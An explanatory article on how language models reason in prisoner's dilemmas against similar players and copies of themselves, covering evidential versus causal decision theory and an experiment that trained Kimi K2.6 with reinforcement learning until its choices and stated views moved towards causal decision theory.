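When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. Six of the newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at a similarity score of 0%. They cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached somewhere between 60% and 80%.

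The remaining models didn't follow this pattern. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as a causal decision theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then less and less until it stopped altogether. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every level.

Many models read the score as the probability *X* that the other player would make the same choice. With the payoffs used earlier for the twins, cooperating is then worth 2*X* − 1. Most of these models assumed that if the other player didn't match their choice, it would defect, as standard game theory recommends. This makes defecting worth 0, so cooperating is better when *X* is above 50%. A few assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever they did, which raises the threshold to 75%, the same as for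 an imperfect twin. Two models can therefore use the same evidential reasoning and act differently at a similarity of 60%.

The models' written reasoning suggests they cooperated for their own benefit. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasons, and it found that the models' own payoffs were an important consideration throughout, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. As similarity rose, arguments that similar reasoners will reach the same decision became steadily more common, appearing in up to 96% of cases.

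To describe this behaviour, Kundu and colleagues define a *similarity equilibrium*. In it, everyone plays the same strategy, and nobody would gain by changing it if each other player made the same change with probability *b* and otherwise kept the shared strategy. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0 and the best strategy for everyone to share when *b* is 1. In the twins' game, a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection gets 2(1 − *b*) on average instead of 1, so cooperation is stable when *b* is at least one half. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation gets 2*b* − 1 on average instead of 0, so defection is unstable when *b* is above one half.

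Kundu and colleagues don't claim that an ideal agent should choose this way, and they note that a causal decision theorist would reject it. It also doesn't fully describe how the models choose. The same threshold of one half applies in the paper's version of a public goods game, but the models had great difficulty cooperating there with more than two players.

An evidential agent should also consider whether the score is evidence about the other player's choice, but many of the models didn't. In a further experiment, the researchers told five of the models which set of questions the score came from. It made little difference whether the questions were Newcomb-like problems, a personality test or an exam. Gemini and Claude even cooperated when the "similarity" came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, and at 100% they still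 cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time respectively.

The models also tended to overestimate how similar they were to each other. They often gave different answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. When the researchers calculated similarity from those answers and showed the models the result, the models defected against each other almost every time. But when a model read another's answers and explanations and judged the similarity itself, it usually gave a high score, and the models then recovered about 62% of the possible gain from cooperation. They may well have cooperated because of a similarity that didn't exist. EDT gives no reason to do that, so a high cooperation rate in this experiment isn't a good measure of how closely a model follows EDT.

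### Training a model towards CDT

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 is one of the models that cooperated with similar partners. In 2026, researchers trained it with reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, and both its choices and stated opinions moved towards causal decision theory.

They wrote 32 short games. In one, two stalls at a fair sell the same goods, and each vendor must either keep its price or cut it. In another, two copies each write a haiku, and a checker looks only for a mention of a river. None of the prompts contained words such as "prisoner" or "twin", but Kimi generally recognised the situation. Half the games used the payoffs from the earlier twin dilemma, and in the other half a lone defector earned 10 instead of 2.

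For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 answers and graded each by its average payoff against the other 15. Suppose *k* of the 16 cooperate. With the smaller payoffs, the grades are

$$\text{Cooperator: }\frac{(k-1)-(16-k)}{15}\qquad \text{Defector: }\frac{2k}{15}$$

If eight cooperate, each cooperator meets seven other cooperators and eight defectors, for an average score of about −0.07. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven other defectors, for an average of about 1.07. The group's average is 0.5. Training makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely, so it reinforces defection.

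A defector's grade is 17/15, or about 1.13, higher than a cooperator's, however many of the group cooperate. When 15 of the 16 cooperate, for example, they get about 0.87 each and the defector gets 2. Yet the group's average is *k*/16, where *k* is the number who cooperate, so it falls from 1 when everyone cooperates to 0 when nobody does. The method can't correct this, because it compares answers only with others in the same group. If all 16 cooperate or all 16 defect, they get the same grade as each other, so the model learns nothing from either group. A 2021 theorem by Bell and colleagues describes a similar tendency towards CDT in simpler learners.

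Grading by actual matches would have made the training noisier without removing the incentive to defect. Suppose two of four answers cooperate and the researchers pair the four at random. One time in three, the cooperators meet each other and each scores 1 more than the defectors. Otherwise, each cooperator meets a defector and scores 3 less. On average, defectors still score 5/3 more than cooperators.

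Defecting in these games doesn't by itself show that a model follows CDT. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt may answer differently. If Kimi knew exactly how likely it was to cooperate, it would learn nothing more about its copy from its own choice, and even EDT would recommend defecting. If it instead thought every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, choosing to cooperate would make it two-thirds confident that its copy would too, which is still below the 75% that EDT requires for cooperation with the smaller payoffs. One commentator who generally prefers FDT thinks that FDT should probably recommend defection here too.

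In a sample from the start of training, Kimi noted that cutting its price was better whatever the other vendor did, but then decided that an identical copy would reason the same way, and held its price. It did the same at step 35, halfway through. At step 70, the end of training, it still noticed that the other vendor was a copy, but concluded that it couldn't influence a simultaneous choice and cut its price. Reinforcing an answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it, which may be why the training's effects spread beyond these games.

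The effect clearly spread. The researchers asked Kimi which decision theory was correct 1,000 times before training and 1,000 times after, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often after training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. If changes in each direction were equally likely, a shift towards CDT at least this lopsided would happen about five times in a million. About 32% of Kimi's EDT-only answers changed to CDT. Only three of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while seven involved a predictor and three were abstract. The trained model still got almost 90% of the understanding questions right, so it hadn't moved towards CDT by forgetting what the theories say.

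Kimi's new opinion depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 after. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered yes in none of 20 attempts both before and after training. In its reasoning, it ended up accepting the forum's view that cooperating is rational. On a DTBench question that mentions LessWrong users' preference for one-boxing, its support for CDT rose from 12% to 25%, a smaller proportional increase than when it was just asked to name a theory.

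The researchers claim only that the experiment shows such an effect is possible. They deliberately chose an easy setup, with one model and very simple games, and they think companies are very unlikely to train their models on games that so directly mirror the twin dilemma. More realistic training with many agents could have similar effects, and there might be far more of it, but the pressure towards CDT could also be much weaker and noisier. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be, and they say a developer who trained a model to favour a different theory might easily override it.

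They also suggest ways to resist the effect. A developer could train a model to find the policy it would selfishly want all its copies to follow, and then to follow it. With the smaller payoffs, that policy is always to cooperate, so there would be no defections to reinforce. But if a lone defector earned 4, a shared policy of cooperating with probability *p* would earn each copy

$$p^2-p(1-p)+4p(1-p)=3p-2p^2$$

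which is highest when *p* is 75%. A model that can't reliably randomise would sometimes defect too often, and training would reinforce those defections until it always defected. The researchers suggest giving the model an outside source of random numbers. Another idea is to tell the model to reason causally during these games, in the hope that it will attribute the reasoning to the instruction and stop once the instruction is gone. They warn that this could backfire, because it might produce enough causal reasoning for the training to reinforce while failing to keep it confined to the games.
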